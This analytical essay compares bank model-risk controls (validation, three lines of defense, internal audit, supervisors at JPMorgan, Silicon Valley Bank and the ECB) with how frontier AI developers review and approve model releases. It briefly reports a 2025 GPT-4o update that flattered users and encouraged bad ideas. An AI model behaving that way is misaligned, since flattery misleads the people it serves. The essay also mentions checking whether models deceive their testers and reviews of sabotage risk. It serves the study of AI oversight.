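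The hurried approval does not appear to have been an isolated lapse. In November 2012 the OCC found that JPMorgan was using several value-at-risk models that it had not properly reviewed. According to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*, the bank says it later strengthened its review group and escalation process and reviewed all its value-at-risk models for market risk. There are very few public examples of validators blocking a model that a business unit badly wanted, so outsiders largely have to rely on banks' own accounts of validators' influence.

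Kwak adds a reason to expect that the errors banks fail to catch will tend to understate risk. If the spreadsheet had doubled the estimated volatility instead of halving it, the traders would have had to cut their positions, and someone would have inspected the model until they found the mistake. Errors that lower the reported risk don't prompt that kind of search. This fits the studies of bank capital described earlier, in which the errors in the estimates tended to save banks money.

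A record of models changed by validation should include the direction of each change. If 25 of 30 changes raised the estimated risk, the validators are probably correcting a bias. If 25 lowered it, business units may be using validation mainly to get relief from risk limits. The subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers estimated risk, which would have flagged Hagan's model before it was used.

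### Who can hold back a frontier model

At frontier developers, evaluators mostly advise the executives who make the decisions. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need either body's approval. The Trust is a group of outsiders that can elect some of the company's directors.

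Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. TIME reported that the new version dropped a promise to hold back models whenever the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new version committed Anthropic to delaying a model if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. An evaluator could therefore convince Anthropic's leaders that a model was dangerous and still not secure a delay, because a competitor was ahead.

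Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company's leadership can accept the remaining risk whatever the Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the board can reverse that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model met the company's own thresholds. This is the closest of the powers described here to a bank's authority to reject a model. But the committee relies on others to report problems, and the framework gives no veto to the evaluators who find them.

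Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers models that reach a "critical capability level", at which they could cause severe harm without further protection. For misuse risks, a company governance body must judge the case for the model's safety adequate before general release. This makes approval a precondition, as it was for bank models under the 2011 guidance. However, the framework does not make clear who could overrule the governance body.

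All three companies have an escalation path, at least on paper. But none of their frameworks specifies what happens if evaluators approve a model on condition that a problem is fixed and the fix is late, a kind of gap that was expensive for JPMorgan.

### Releases that changed after review

Developers have delayed or altered several releases for safety reasons. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing and adjustment. In July 2025 it postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed more safety tests, and released the model in early August. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, because its tests could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected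 partners, because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities.

These cases show that internal testing can affect a release, and some of the delays were probably costly. They are weaker evidence of influence in the guidance's sense, because in each case the company's leaders announced the decision as their own. The most convincing evidence would be a case in which evaluators stopped a release that executives wanted, but a company has little reason to publish that.

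The public record is clearer on testers failing to stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update did well in automated tests and users in a trial liked it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The model flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI then admitted that the release was a mistake and said it would let such concerns block future launches, even when the metrics looked good. As at JPMorgan, reviewers had noticed a problem before the model went into use. The harm was smaller, partly because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could replace it quickly.

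Review can also fail because someone bypasses it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the board's approval. The power to block a model is useful only if engineers cannot launch it without the reviewers' consent, for example because the release system requires their sign-off.

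### A limit about to break and a rival about to launch

The traders at JPMorgan had already exceeded a limit, and their exception would expire in eight days. A frontier developer is more likely to learn that a competitor will launch a similar model next week. In both situations, a reviewer's approval relieves the pressure immediately, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and comes later.

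JPMorgan's breached limit showed managers that the portfolio had become more dangerous by the bank's own measure, and the bank's rules already prescribed a response. A rival's launch gives a developer no evidence about whether its own model is safe, but it does give the developer an argument for release: holding back will not protect the public if people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere.

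This argument is sometimes right, and developers have written it into their rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but the company would be judging them just when it most wanted to launch. The 2011 bank guidance had no equivalent, so a bank could not justify using an unvalidated lending model by pointing out that a competitor had one.

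The competitive pressure on AI evaluators is also more constant. JPMorgan's reviewers faced an emergency, and a bank can go months without one, but rival AI developers launch models so often that evaluators may be under pressure almost all the time. If they give way slightly at each launch, no single decision will look like a scandal.

Developers can also change the standard instead of the model, as the traders did. Eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, a revised policy took effect that no longer required the model to be secured against theft by some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, and it may have been reasonable, since defending against such insiders is extremely hard. It also concerned protecting the model's weights rather than measuring the model's danger. But the timing resembles JPMorgan's, and the remedy would be the same. When a company relaxes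 a test or threshold shortly before a release that depends on it, evaluators should report the result under both the old and new standards, and someone who does not benefit from the launch should approve the change.

Holding back a model is easier when there is an acceptable alternative. JPMorgan's old model still worked, and its traders could have sold some positions at a painful but roughly known price. A developer can keep offering its previous model while evaluators finish their work. It can also release the new one to a few customers, or without the abilities that cause concern. Letting evaluators impose these smaller restrictions themselves would probably do more good than giving them a veto they would rarely dare to use. Executives could still overrule them, but only in writing, with a copy to the board and an end date for the exception.

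## Three lines of defense and internal audit

Putting an end date on an exception protects a bank only if someone later checks that the exception ended. Internal auditors do this. They check both the business units and the risk function, and they report to the board. They are the last of the three lines of defense, a model that Schuett wants AI developers to copy, although critics blame it for some of the banks' worst failures.

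### One model in three sets of hands

In the FDIC text of the 2011 guidance, the bank agencies divided the work into ownership, controls and compliance, and treated internal audit separately. They did not use the phrase "three lines". Compliance was a duty of owners and control staff rather than a separate department. They had to follow the bank's policies and keep records showing that they had.

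The lending department owned the lending model, so it had to make sure its staff used the model properly, report new or changed models promptly, and give the validators all the information they needed. If a programmer changed how the model read an applicant's income, the lending department had to tell the risk function, because nobody else was likely to know.

The risk function arranges the validation, sets limits on the model's use, and passes on the findings with a plan for fixing the problems. Suppose it has allowed the new version to be used for up to 500 loans until 30 June, the limit described earlier.

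In September an auditor checks whether the validators finished by 30 June and counts the loans. She doesn't refit the model or repeat the validators' tests, because the agencies did not want auditors to duplicate that work. If the branches made 640 loans, they lent $12.8 million under a limit meant to hold the exposure to $10 million. Even if every borrower repays, the board should hear that the risk function either missed the excess or noticed it and did nothing.

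The agencies also wanted auditors to check whether the model inventory was complete and the data reliable. The auditors' hardest task was to judge the validators' objectivity, competence and standing, and whether they had "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies". Auditors needed to understand modeling to do this. An auditor who did some of the validation could not help assess the whole framework.

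An audit can easily miss problems. If 20 of a bank's 400 models are overdue for validation and the auditor examines 40 at random, there is about a 12 percent chance that she picks none of the 20. She could find all 20 by sorting the inventory by due date, but that would not reveal a model that the lending department never listed. To find an unlisted model, she has to start from another record, such as the department's software bills.

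The agencies cut most of this detail in 2026. In the Federal Reserve letter, they describe what auditors generally do "in cases where internal audit is part of" a bank's model risk management, which suggests that a bank could leave its auditors out.

### The OCC's standards for large banks

The OCC sets out the three roles more fully in its 2014 "heightened standards" for large banks, which cover all major risks, not just models. These standards have more force than the guidance on models ever had, because the OCC issued them under a statute that lets it demand a plan from a bank that falls short, and then issue an order if the bank doesn't follow through.

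The OCC calls the three groups front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. It protects the last two mainly through rules on how the bank appoints and pays their leaders. The head of risk sits one level below the chief executive, and no front line executive may oversee the risk function. The board or its risk committee approves the head of risk's appointment, removal and pay, so a head of lending who wanted a more agreeable head of risk would need that approval to make the change. The board's audit committee gives the head of audit similar protection.

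The standards also require the risk function to tell both the chief executive and the board when it differs significantly with a front line unit over a risk, and to tell the board when it differs with the chief executive. None of the frontier developers' frameworks described earlier gives evaluators an equivalent duty, and it would be easy to add.

Auditors report in writing to the audit committee. They have to identify the root cause of each material problem, determine whether it affects one unit or several, and judge how well the other two groups find and fix problems themselves. For the 640 loans, the auditor would have to find out why the branches exceeded the limit. If the cause was that no system counted loans across branches, the auditor would also have to check whether other limits had the same gap.

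The standards apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and to some smaller banks that belong to the same group as one of these or have highly complex operations. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, to reduce the burden on banks and focus on those that pose the greatest risk to the banking system. According to KPMG (2026), the OCC expects this to cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. The OCC had not listed a final rule by early September 2026, so the $50 billion threshold appears to be still in force. In April, though, it had already loosened other requirements by rescinding its guidelines on recovery planning for large banks.

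### Where the lines fail

Schuett summarizes four weaknesses of the three lines of defense that Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto described in a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors. People in the business units have often had more reason to make profits than to reduce risk. Risk staff can be too close to those people and come to share their appetite for risk. They may also lack the skill to challenge the business units. The quality of internal audit depends on the knowledge and experience of the individual auditors.

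The risk function is meant to counter the bad incentives of business units, but it depends on those units for information. Maria Zhivitskaya, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, pointed out that risk staff may not realize they see only what the business chooses to show them. If the lending department doesn't mention the change to the income field, the validator will examine the old version of the model and approve it in good faith.

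The OCC's rules on appointment and pay reasonably address the worry about closeness, at least for the head of risk. They do less for a junior validator who works with the lenders every day and may hope to join them. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, gave in to the traders even though they belonged to a separate risk division.

Another objection is that three layers of checking make everyone feel safer than they are. Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, and Zhivitskaya wrote in a 2018 article that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose one validator, knowing that nobody else will check the model, catches 90 percent of serious faults. The bank then creates three lines, and each group relaxes because the other two are there. If each group now catches only half of the faults, and their misses are independent, 12.5 percent of faults get past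 all three, compared with 10 percent under the single validator.

*Changing Banking for Good*, the 2013 final report of the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the three lines had created a misplaced sense of security in British banks. It found that responsibilities had become blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the work had become a matter of following the process without using judgment. The commission had spent about a year questioning bankers and regulators after a series of scandals, so it had seen many failures and had less reason to look for cases in which the lines had worked.

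Some critics would add more lines. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth, made up of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya also criticized the three lines, but they considered them the most carefully worked-out system available and thought extra lines would overcomplicate it. A fourth line would at least bring in people the bank doesn't employ. But if the problem is that each group relies on the others, another group could make it worse.

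Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but doesn't think they undermine the whole approach, because so much depends on how a company implements it. He is probably right about that, but after any failure a defender can say that the bank implemented the three lines badly. Testing the structure itself would require comparing companies that have it with similar ones that don't.

### Wide adoption, little evidence

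That comparison would be hard to make because most large companies already have the three lines. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organization followed the approach. This figure excludes auditors who had never heard of it, so actual adoption was lower. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent said their organization had adopted it, and the share was 96 percent among those at financial institutions. The respondents in both surveys were auditors, whose profession promotes the approach and forms its third line.

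Schuett found no study that directly tested whether the structure reduces risk. The closest was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, which found that companies that more closely followed the practices of the first two lines had better financial results. Financial results are weak evidence about safety, and well-run companies may simply be better at both following the practices and making money.

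There is more research on internal audit by itself. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company removes many differences between companies, but the sample was small and the study measured managers' impressions. An audited manager may feel safer even if nothing has changed, which is what the critics fear. Other studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud.

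Schuett suggests several reasons for the lack of evidence on whether the three lines of defense work. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to a structure, companies implement the lines in very different ways, and scholars often study financial performance because practitioners care about it. Past banking scandals are weak evidence against the approach, and its popularity is weak evidence for it, though companies may keep it mainly out of habit.

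More recent work on AI has not filled the gap. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety practices at the frontier often do not match established risk management, but they left risk governance out of their review to keep its scope manageable. For now, the case for the three lines rests on plausibility, so a developer that adopts them should also measure whether they work, for example by planting a known fault in a model's test file and seeing which group finds it.

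### Schuett's design for an AI company

In Schuett's design, the first line consists of the people who do research and build products. Each product manager or lead researcher has to identify the risks of their project, estimate how likely and severe they are, reduce them, and make sure the work complies with the law. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives, because each might leave the problem to the other.

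The second line would be a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance staff. They would help with matters outside the researchers' expertise, such as what a new law requires, and would challenge how the researchers handle risk. To do this, they might track the number of incidents or the share of staff who have had safety training. Incident counts can mislead, because a team that records few incidents may be careful or may just be bad at noticing them.

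Schuett would generally not give this job to a company's technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. At large technology companies, he would expand the existing risk team, because creating a new one for AI might leave people unsure who was in charge. Relying on existing risk teams is the weakest part of the design, since by his own account they deal mostly with lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. They could draw up a good risk register but probably couldn't tell whether a test for bioweapons ability was any good. Lack of skill has also been one of the main failings of risk functions in banks. It would be better to move some technical safety staff into the risk function and change whom they report to, so that the people who challenge the researchers understand the research.

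The third line is internal audit. Large technology companies generally already have an audit team and would assign some of its members to AI. A smaller developer could start with a single person. An ethics board independent of management could share the work. Auditors would look for flaws in policies, such as a way for researchers to get around a required impact assessment, and would assess whether the three lines were working.

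The internal auditors Schuett describes would also do more than a bank's. They could examine a model and its training data, or hire a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. The bank agencies would have counted much of this as validation, and they did not let the same auditors test models and then assess the whole framework. If a developer has only one auditor, that auditor should probably assess the framework and leave the testing to others, because nobody else in the company would be checking whether the testing was honest.

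### What auditors could do at a frontier developer

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a fuller case for the third line. A developer's safety framework may require it to pause if its safeguards are inadequate. Because a pause would be very expensive, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and they may follow the framework only superficially. Auditors could check whether this is happening by attending their meetings, interviewing them and reading the documents.

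Some of this audit work requires no special knowledge of AI. Suppose a developer promises to finish testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely. An auditor could list the 12 versions that staff used during the year, find each version's date of first use in the computing logs, and compare it with the date of the test report. If three of the reports came later, the developer broke its promise three times.

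Judging whether the tests were any good is harder. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the company decides which tests to run, and ask other developers what they test for. Auditors could also use an initial set of results to predict later ones. If the predictions fail, executives should put less trust in what a test implies about real use. When researchers discuss a worrying result, an auditor could sit in and challenge attempts to explain it away. Auditors with enough technical skill could also test whether a model deceives its testers.

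Schuett's second argument is that internal audit helps inform the board, whose outside members work part-time. A chief risk officer tells them how large a risk is, and a head of audit tells them how far to trust that estimate. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether an audit function would have changed anything. An auditor could have checked particular claims, such as whether a review had taken place, but could not have repaired a general loss of trust.

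He also proposes that auditors receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not want to tell a manager who is keen to release it, and going public could spread harmful information. An auditor could take the concern to the board in confidence. Internal audit does not typically have this role, and the arrangement would work only if staff believed that the auditors were independent.

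Schuett admits that internal auditors might not be independent of management. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, even when the auditors formally report directly to the board, so he regards outside auditors as a necessary complement. Internal auditors know the company better, see confidential research and can monitor the company all year, whereas an outside audit usually covers a single moment. But a chief executive who controls the internal auditors' budget or promotions can undo much of that advantage.

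Auditing also slows releases. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods for testing GPT-4, and repeating the work could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company. Executives may disagree if a rival is about to launch, but auditors could reduce this conflict by examining the testing methods between releases.

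The most immediate obstacle is that few candidates know both AI and auditing. Schuett also found no established method for auditing frontier AI. He suggests hiring some auditors and teaching them AI, and training some AI governance specialists as auditors. Existing auditors could start comparing dates in logs now, but judging the tests will have to wait until there are people with both skills.

### The EU's division of responsibility

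The European Union has written a version of the three lines into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter divides responsibility for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, into four parts. A developer can assign them as it sees fit, but if it follows the allocation below, regulators will presume it has met this part of the Code.

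| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code | Nearest equivalent in the OCC's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or other independent body | The board and its risk and audit committees |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Front line units |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not also run research or products | Independent risk management |
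| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with supporting staff | Internal audit |

The Code's second line is better than Schuett's because the executive in charge could be a head of safety as easily as a conventional chief risk officer. The requirement to keep that job separate from research also has some practical effect. If Anthropic gave the job only to a Responsible Scaling Officer who was also chief science officer, as its officer was in October 2024, it could not rely on the presumption and would have to show in another way that its arrangement was suitable.

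The Code has weaker safeguards than the OCC's standards for disagreements between these people. It encourages developers to give safety staff independence and suitable incentives, but it does not require the board to approve the monitoring executive's pay or removal, or require that executive to tell the board about a dispute with the chief executive. It also lists internal audit among the bodies that might hold a responsibility "if available", so a developer without an internal audit function can make other arrangements.

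Signatories tell the EU's AI Office how they allocate roles, but the public may see only a summary. When Schuett last revised his paper, in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and a company might have one under another name. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has internal auditors, but Schuett wrote in an earlier paper that such teams often neglect AI's risks to society.

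No frontier developer appears to have published an internal audit of its safety work since then. Anthropic has disclosed the closest equivalents. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted some lapses, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. A year later it published its stress-testing team's critique of its report on sabotage risk. Both disclosures are useful, and the late evaluations are the kind of lapse an auditor would find by comparing dates. But as far as Anthropic has disclosed, neither the review nor the critique came from auditors who answer to the board.

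A stock market listing would bring a developer closer to having such auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, though Nasdaq does not. But the exchange's rule does not mention safety tests, and auditors at a newly listed company could easily spend their first years on its accounts.

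## Bank supervisors as the outside check

Internal auditors, like validators, work for the company they check. A bank also answers to examiners, who work for the government and can order it to make changes. In Europe, examiners found thousands of faults in models that banks had already validated. At Silicon Valley Bank, American examiners noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but acted too late.

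### How examiners check the validators

The largest US banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year, often with desks in the bank's own offices. Smaller banks see fewer examiners, for a few weeks at a time. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs, so a bank can't withhold a validation report from them. Examiners must keep what they learn confidential. This makes banks more willing to share damaging material, but outsiders have a hard time judging how good the examiners are.

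Examiners rarely repeat a validation. An examiner might pick the lending model from the inventory and read the validator's file. If the file shows that the model treats monthly income as annual income, she asks when the lending department promised to fix this and whether it did. She may also interview the validator without the head of lending in the room. An internal auditor could do much of this work, but the bank has no control over the examiner's pay.

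If a supervisor finds a serious weakness, she can issue a formal finding. A "matter requiring attention" means the bank must fix the problem by an agreed date, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is the more urgent version. Findings can also lower a bank's ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 5, and a poor rating can prevent the bank from buying other banks.

The next step is enforcement, which may begin with a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that the public usually doesn't see. Under the statute described in the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies can also fine a bank, order it to stop a practice, or end its deposit insurance. In January 2013, after the London Whale losses, the OCC ordered JPMorgan to improve its model risk management, among other controls.

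### The objection to Citigroup's capital plan

From 2011 the Federal Reserve had another way to put pressure on the largest banks. Each year these banks submitted a capital plan, which set out the dividends and share buybacks they wanted to make and forecast how they would fare in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve could object to a plan if it did not trust how the bank had produced its forecasts, even if the bank had plenty of capital.

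In March 2014, the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's plan to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 5 cents. Citigroup had enough capital to pass the numerical test, but the Federal Reserve found weaknesses in how the bank projected revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global business, and in how it designed its stress scenarios. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before, and Citigroup had not done enough about them. The dividend stayed at 1 cent for another year.

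When poor modeling leads to an objection like this, shareholders lose money and the chief executive is embarrassed, which helps validators justify their budget much more than a memo would. The objection was also imprecise. The Federal Reserve published only a short explanation, so outsiders could not tell which models were at fault or whether Citigroup's validators had already complained about them. In 2019 the Federal Reserve stopped using such objections for most large banks, saying that their capital planning had improved.

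### Validating the supervisors' models

The Federal Reserve also runs its own models, which project how much each large bank would lose in the same hypothetical recession. An error in one of them can distort the results of every bank in the test, so these models need independent validation at least as much as a bank's own models do. The Federal Reserve set up a validation group separate from the people who built the models, and in 2012 it added an advisory council of outside academics.

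Its inspector general reviewed the arrangement in October 2015 and found problems that also occur in banks. The validation work was vulnerable to the loss of key staff, the inventory of models lacked useful information, and reviewers did not always make clear what they had been unable to check.

In November 2016 the GAO reported that the Federal Reserve managed the risk in its individual models but not in the system of models that produced the final results. Suppose a stress test shows a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets finishing the recession with a capital ratio of 7 percent. If one model understates loan losses by $1 billion and another overstates revenue by $1 billion, each error raises the reported ratio by one percentage point, and the true ratio is 5 percent. In 2011 the agencies had asked banks to consider the risk of all their models together, which the Federal Reserve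 was not fully doing itself.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models in full and taking comments on them. Outsiders could then look for errors, but banks could also buy more of the assets that the models wrongly treat as safe. A public body that tests AI models would face the same choice about whether to publish its test questions.

### What the ECB found in validated models

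The European Central Bank review that criticized some banks' validation units mainly re-examined capital models that the banks had validated and supervisors had approved. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Investigators made more than 5,800 findings, almost 90 per bank, and rated about 30 percent of them severe.

Many of the models resembled the lending model, since they estimated losses on loans to households and small firms. The banks were generally able to build adequate models of this kind, and more than 70 percent of investigations found nothing severely wrong with how they calculated yearly default rates. But 67 percent of investigations led to at least one severe finding about the default probabilities, often that the model was poor at separating good borrowers from bad ones. Estimates of how much a bank loses when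 a borrower defaults were worse, with severe findings in 95 percent of the investigations that examined them.

Supervisors who investigated banks' models of the risk that a trading partner fails to pay found more problems with validation and governance than with any other topic. Every investigation found at least one such problem, and 60 percent found a severe one.

After the review, the ECB issued or was preparing 253 binding decisions, of which 74 percent restricted how a bank could use a model or changed its results. The ECB estimated that these limits, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. For a bank with €10 billion of equity and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all covered by the review, a 12 percent rise would cut the capital ratio from 10 percent to 8.9 percent.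 The average fall across the banks was only 0.71 percentage points, partly because the review did not cover all their assets.

The 12 percent reflects more than banks' underestimation of risk. Some of it came from approved model changes rather than from limits. The ECB also acted immediately when a fault left a bank with too little capital, and had less reason to hurry when a fault left it with too much. It acknowledged that some findings arose because the rules were unclear or countries had interpreted them differently. It concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to the limits.

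Even so, roughly 1,700 severe findings are a lot for models that had already been through validation. Either the validators missed these faults or they could not get them fixed. The supervisors who first approved the models had not dealt with them either, so an outside authority was not enough by itself. The ECB had an advantage because its investigators used one method at many banks, which made it easier to see when a bank's approach was unusual.

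The ECB was more likely to tell a bank to change a calculation, such as the default rate, when the rules prescribed how to do it. When banks could design their own approach, the ECB often asked only for better documentation, analysis and justification. An examiner at a frontier AI developer would mostly be limited to similar requests, because there is no agreed way to measure most of the dangers. Until there is, outside examination may improve developers' documentation more than their models.

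### Silicon Valley Bank's changed assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, mostly from uninsured deposits, and it invested much of the money in long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more interest.

The bank measured this danger in two ways. One measure estimated its net interest income, the interest it earned minus the interest it paid, over the next year. The other, the economic value of equity, compared the present value of everything the bank owned with the present value of everything it owed. It captured losses over the whole life of the bonds, and from 2017 the bank intermittently breached its own limits for long-term interest rate risk.

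In April 2022 the bank responded by changing the model. When rates rise, the present value of what a bank owes its depositors also falls, and it falls further if the bank assumes they will leave their money for longer. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds and $90 billion of deposits, and a one-point rise in rates cuts the value of the bonds by 4 percent, or $4 billion. If the bank assumes the value of its deposits would fall by 2 percent, that offsets $1.8 billion and leaves a loss of $2.2 billion. If it assumes 3 percent, the loss on the same bonds and deposits is only $1.3 billion.

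Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and some analysis of its own. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of a review published in April 2023, calls the change poorly supported. Many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and rising rates give depositors a reason to move their money sooner. The change brought the measure back within its limits only temporarily. Meanwhile, the bank was removing the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, because it had become more worried that rates would fall.

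In October the bank changed a second model, its liquidity stress test, which estimates how much cash it would need if depositors withdrew money in a crisis. At the end of August, the test had shown a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion. New assumptions about two items cut the estimated need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Like JPMorgan's traders, the bank's managers had exceeded a limit and adopted a model that produced lower estimates of risk.

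The internal checks were weak. The bank did no back-testing of its interest rate models and little sensitivity testing. Its financial risk group tended to collaborate with the business rather than challenge it. Internal auditors had been reporting problems since December 2020, including incorrect data and poor governance of the models, but lacked the standing to get these problems fixed.

### What supervisors saw, and why they were late

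Examiners saw in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that the bank was exceeding its interest rate limits, but they raised their concerns only as written advice or spoken observations and made no formal finding. One examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and model risk as well. In January 2022 the bank discussed its plan to change the deposit assumption with supervisors, who recorded no concern. The supervisors considered a full examination of interest rate risk that year but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 so that they could look at governance and liquidity first.

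The model's failure became obvious in October 2022. It had predicted that rising rates would increase the bank's net interest income, but managers now told supervisors that this income was about to fall. On 15 November the examiners issued a formal finding that the simulations were unreliable. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for market risk from 2 to 3, but the bank failed before they had sent the letter notifying it of the downgrade. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds, and the next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. California's bank regulator closed it on 10 March.

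Supervisors had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times as many as its peers had. But they had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding that they never delivered. The Federal Reserve gave several reasons for such delays. The bank had earned satisfactory ratings when it was smaller, and the supervisory team that took over in 2021 was reluctant to lower them quickly. Examiners in San Francisco usually sought agreement from Washington before changing a rating. Because of long transition periods, many of the tougher rules for large banks did not yet apply to the bank.

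Staff also told the reviewers that policy had shifted in the preceding years. They felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticizing them, although no written rule required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned memorandum on the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly.

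In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness drew a different lesson, arguing that examiners already had considerable tools but had drifted into something like management consulting when they should have concentrated on the core financial risks. The Federal Reserve's list of findings gives this some support. Of the ten findings examiners issued on the bank's general safety and soundness from October 2022 through January 2023, seven concerned computer systems and information security, and only one concerned the interest rate models.

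Both accounts are partly right. The examiners spent too little of their time on the risk that mattered most, and they were too slow to act on what they found. But faster action may not have saved the bank. By November 2022 rates had already risen sharply, and forcing the bank to sell its bonds would have made the losses public sooner. The best time to insist on a better model was 2020 or 2021, when rates were near zero, the bank was still buying bonds, and the flaw in the model had done no visible damage.

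### A higher bar for criticism

In 2025 and 2026 the agencies adopted something close to the second reading. To support their August 2026 rule, the OCC and FDIC cited Silicon Valley Bank as evidence that supervisors should focus on material financial risks. Bowman said the Federal Reserve was prioritizing the matters that cause banks to fail. The agencies also wanted to reduce costs. One commenter on the rule had complained that many findings were unrelated to financial risk and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands.

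The Federal Reserve set out its changes in a staff memo, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026). Examiners may make a formal finding on safety grounds only if there is a "significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's financial condition, or if significant harm has already occurred. Enforcement over an unsafe practice requires an abnormal probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially more than significant. Examiners can express lesser concerns as observations, which do not bind the bank.

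Under the memo, examiners should also normally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, and should close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. If it doesn't last, they can issue a new finding. Examiners can repeat the auditors' work if they have judged the audit function to be ineffective. At Silicon Valley Bank, they did not reach that judgment until May 2022, ten months before the bank failed.

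Some of the changes should help validators. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will usually treat it as an observation rather than a formal finding. This removes some of the bank's incentive to want fewer faults written down by its validators. Examiners must also describe each deficiency plainly enough for a typical employee to understand what a fix would involve.

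Another change would make a review like the ECB's harder. Examiners of the largest banks may no longer compare practices across several banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. These comparisons take a lot of work, and banks complain that examiners use them to require every bank to match the best practice in the group. But without comparisons, examiners will find it harder to notice the kind of small, profitable bias that economists found by comparing lenders.

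Critics of the OCC and FDIC rule objected most to the word "likely" in its test for practices that have not yet done material harm. Some commenters argued that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. Others said the test would miss dangers that are improbable but severe. For example, a flaw with a 5 percent chance of wiping out half a bank's capital might not count. The agencies declined to attach a percentage or a time limit to "likely", so the test's effect will depend largely on how examiners and courts interpret the word.

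Commenters also argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. They added that examiners could still make observations about such weaknesses. This is not very reassuring, because Silicon Valley Bank received advice and observations about its interest rate risk in 2020 and 2021.

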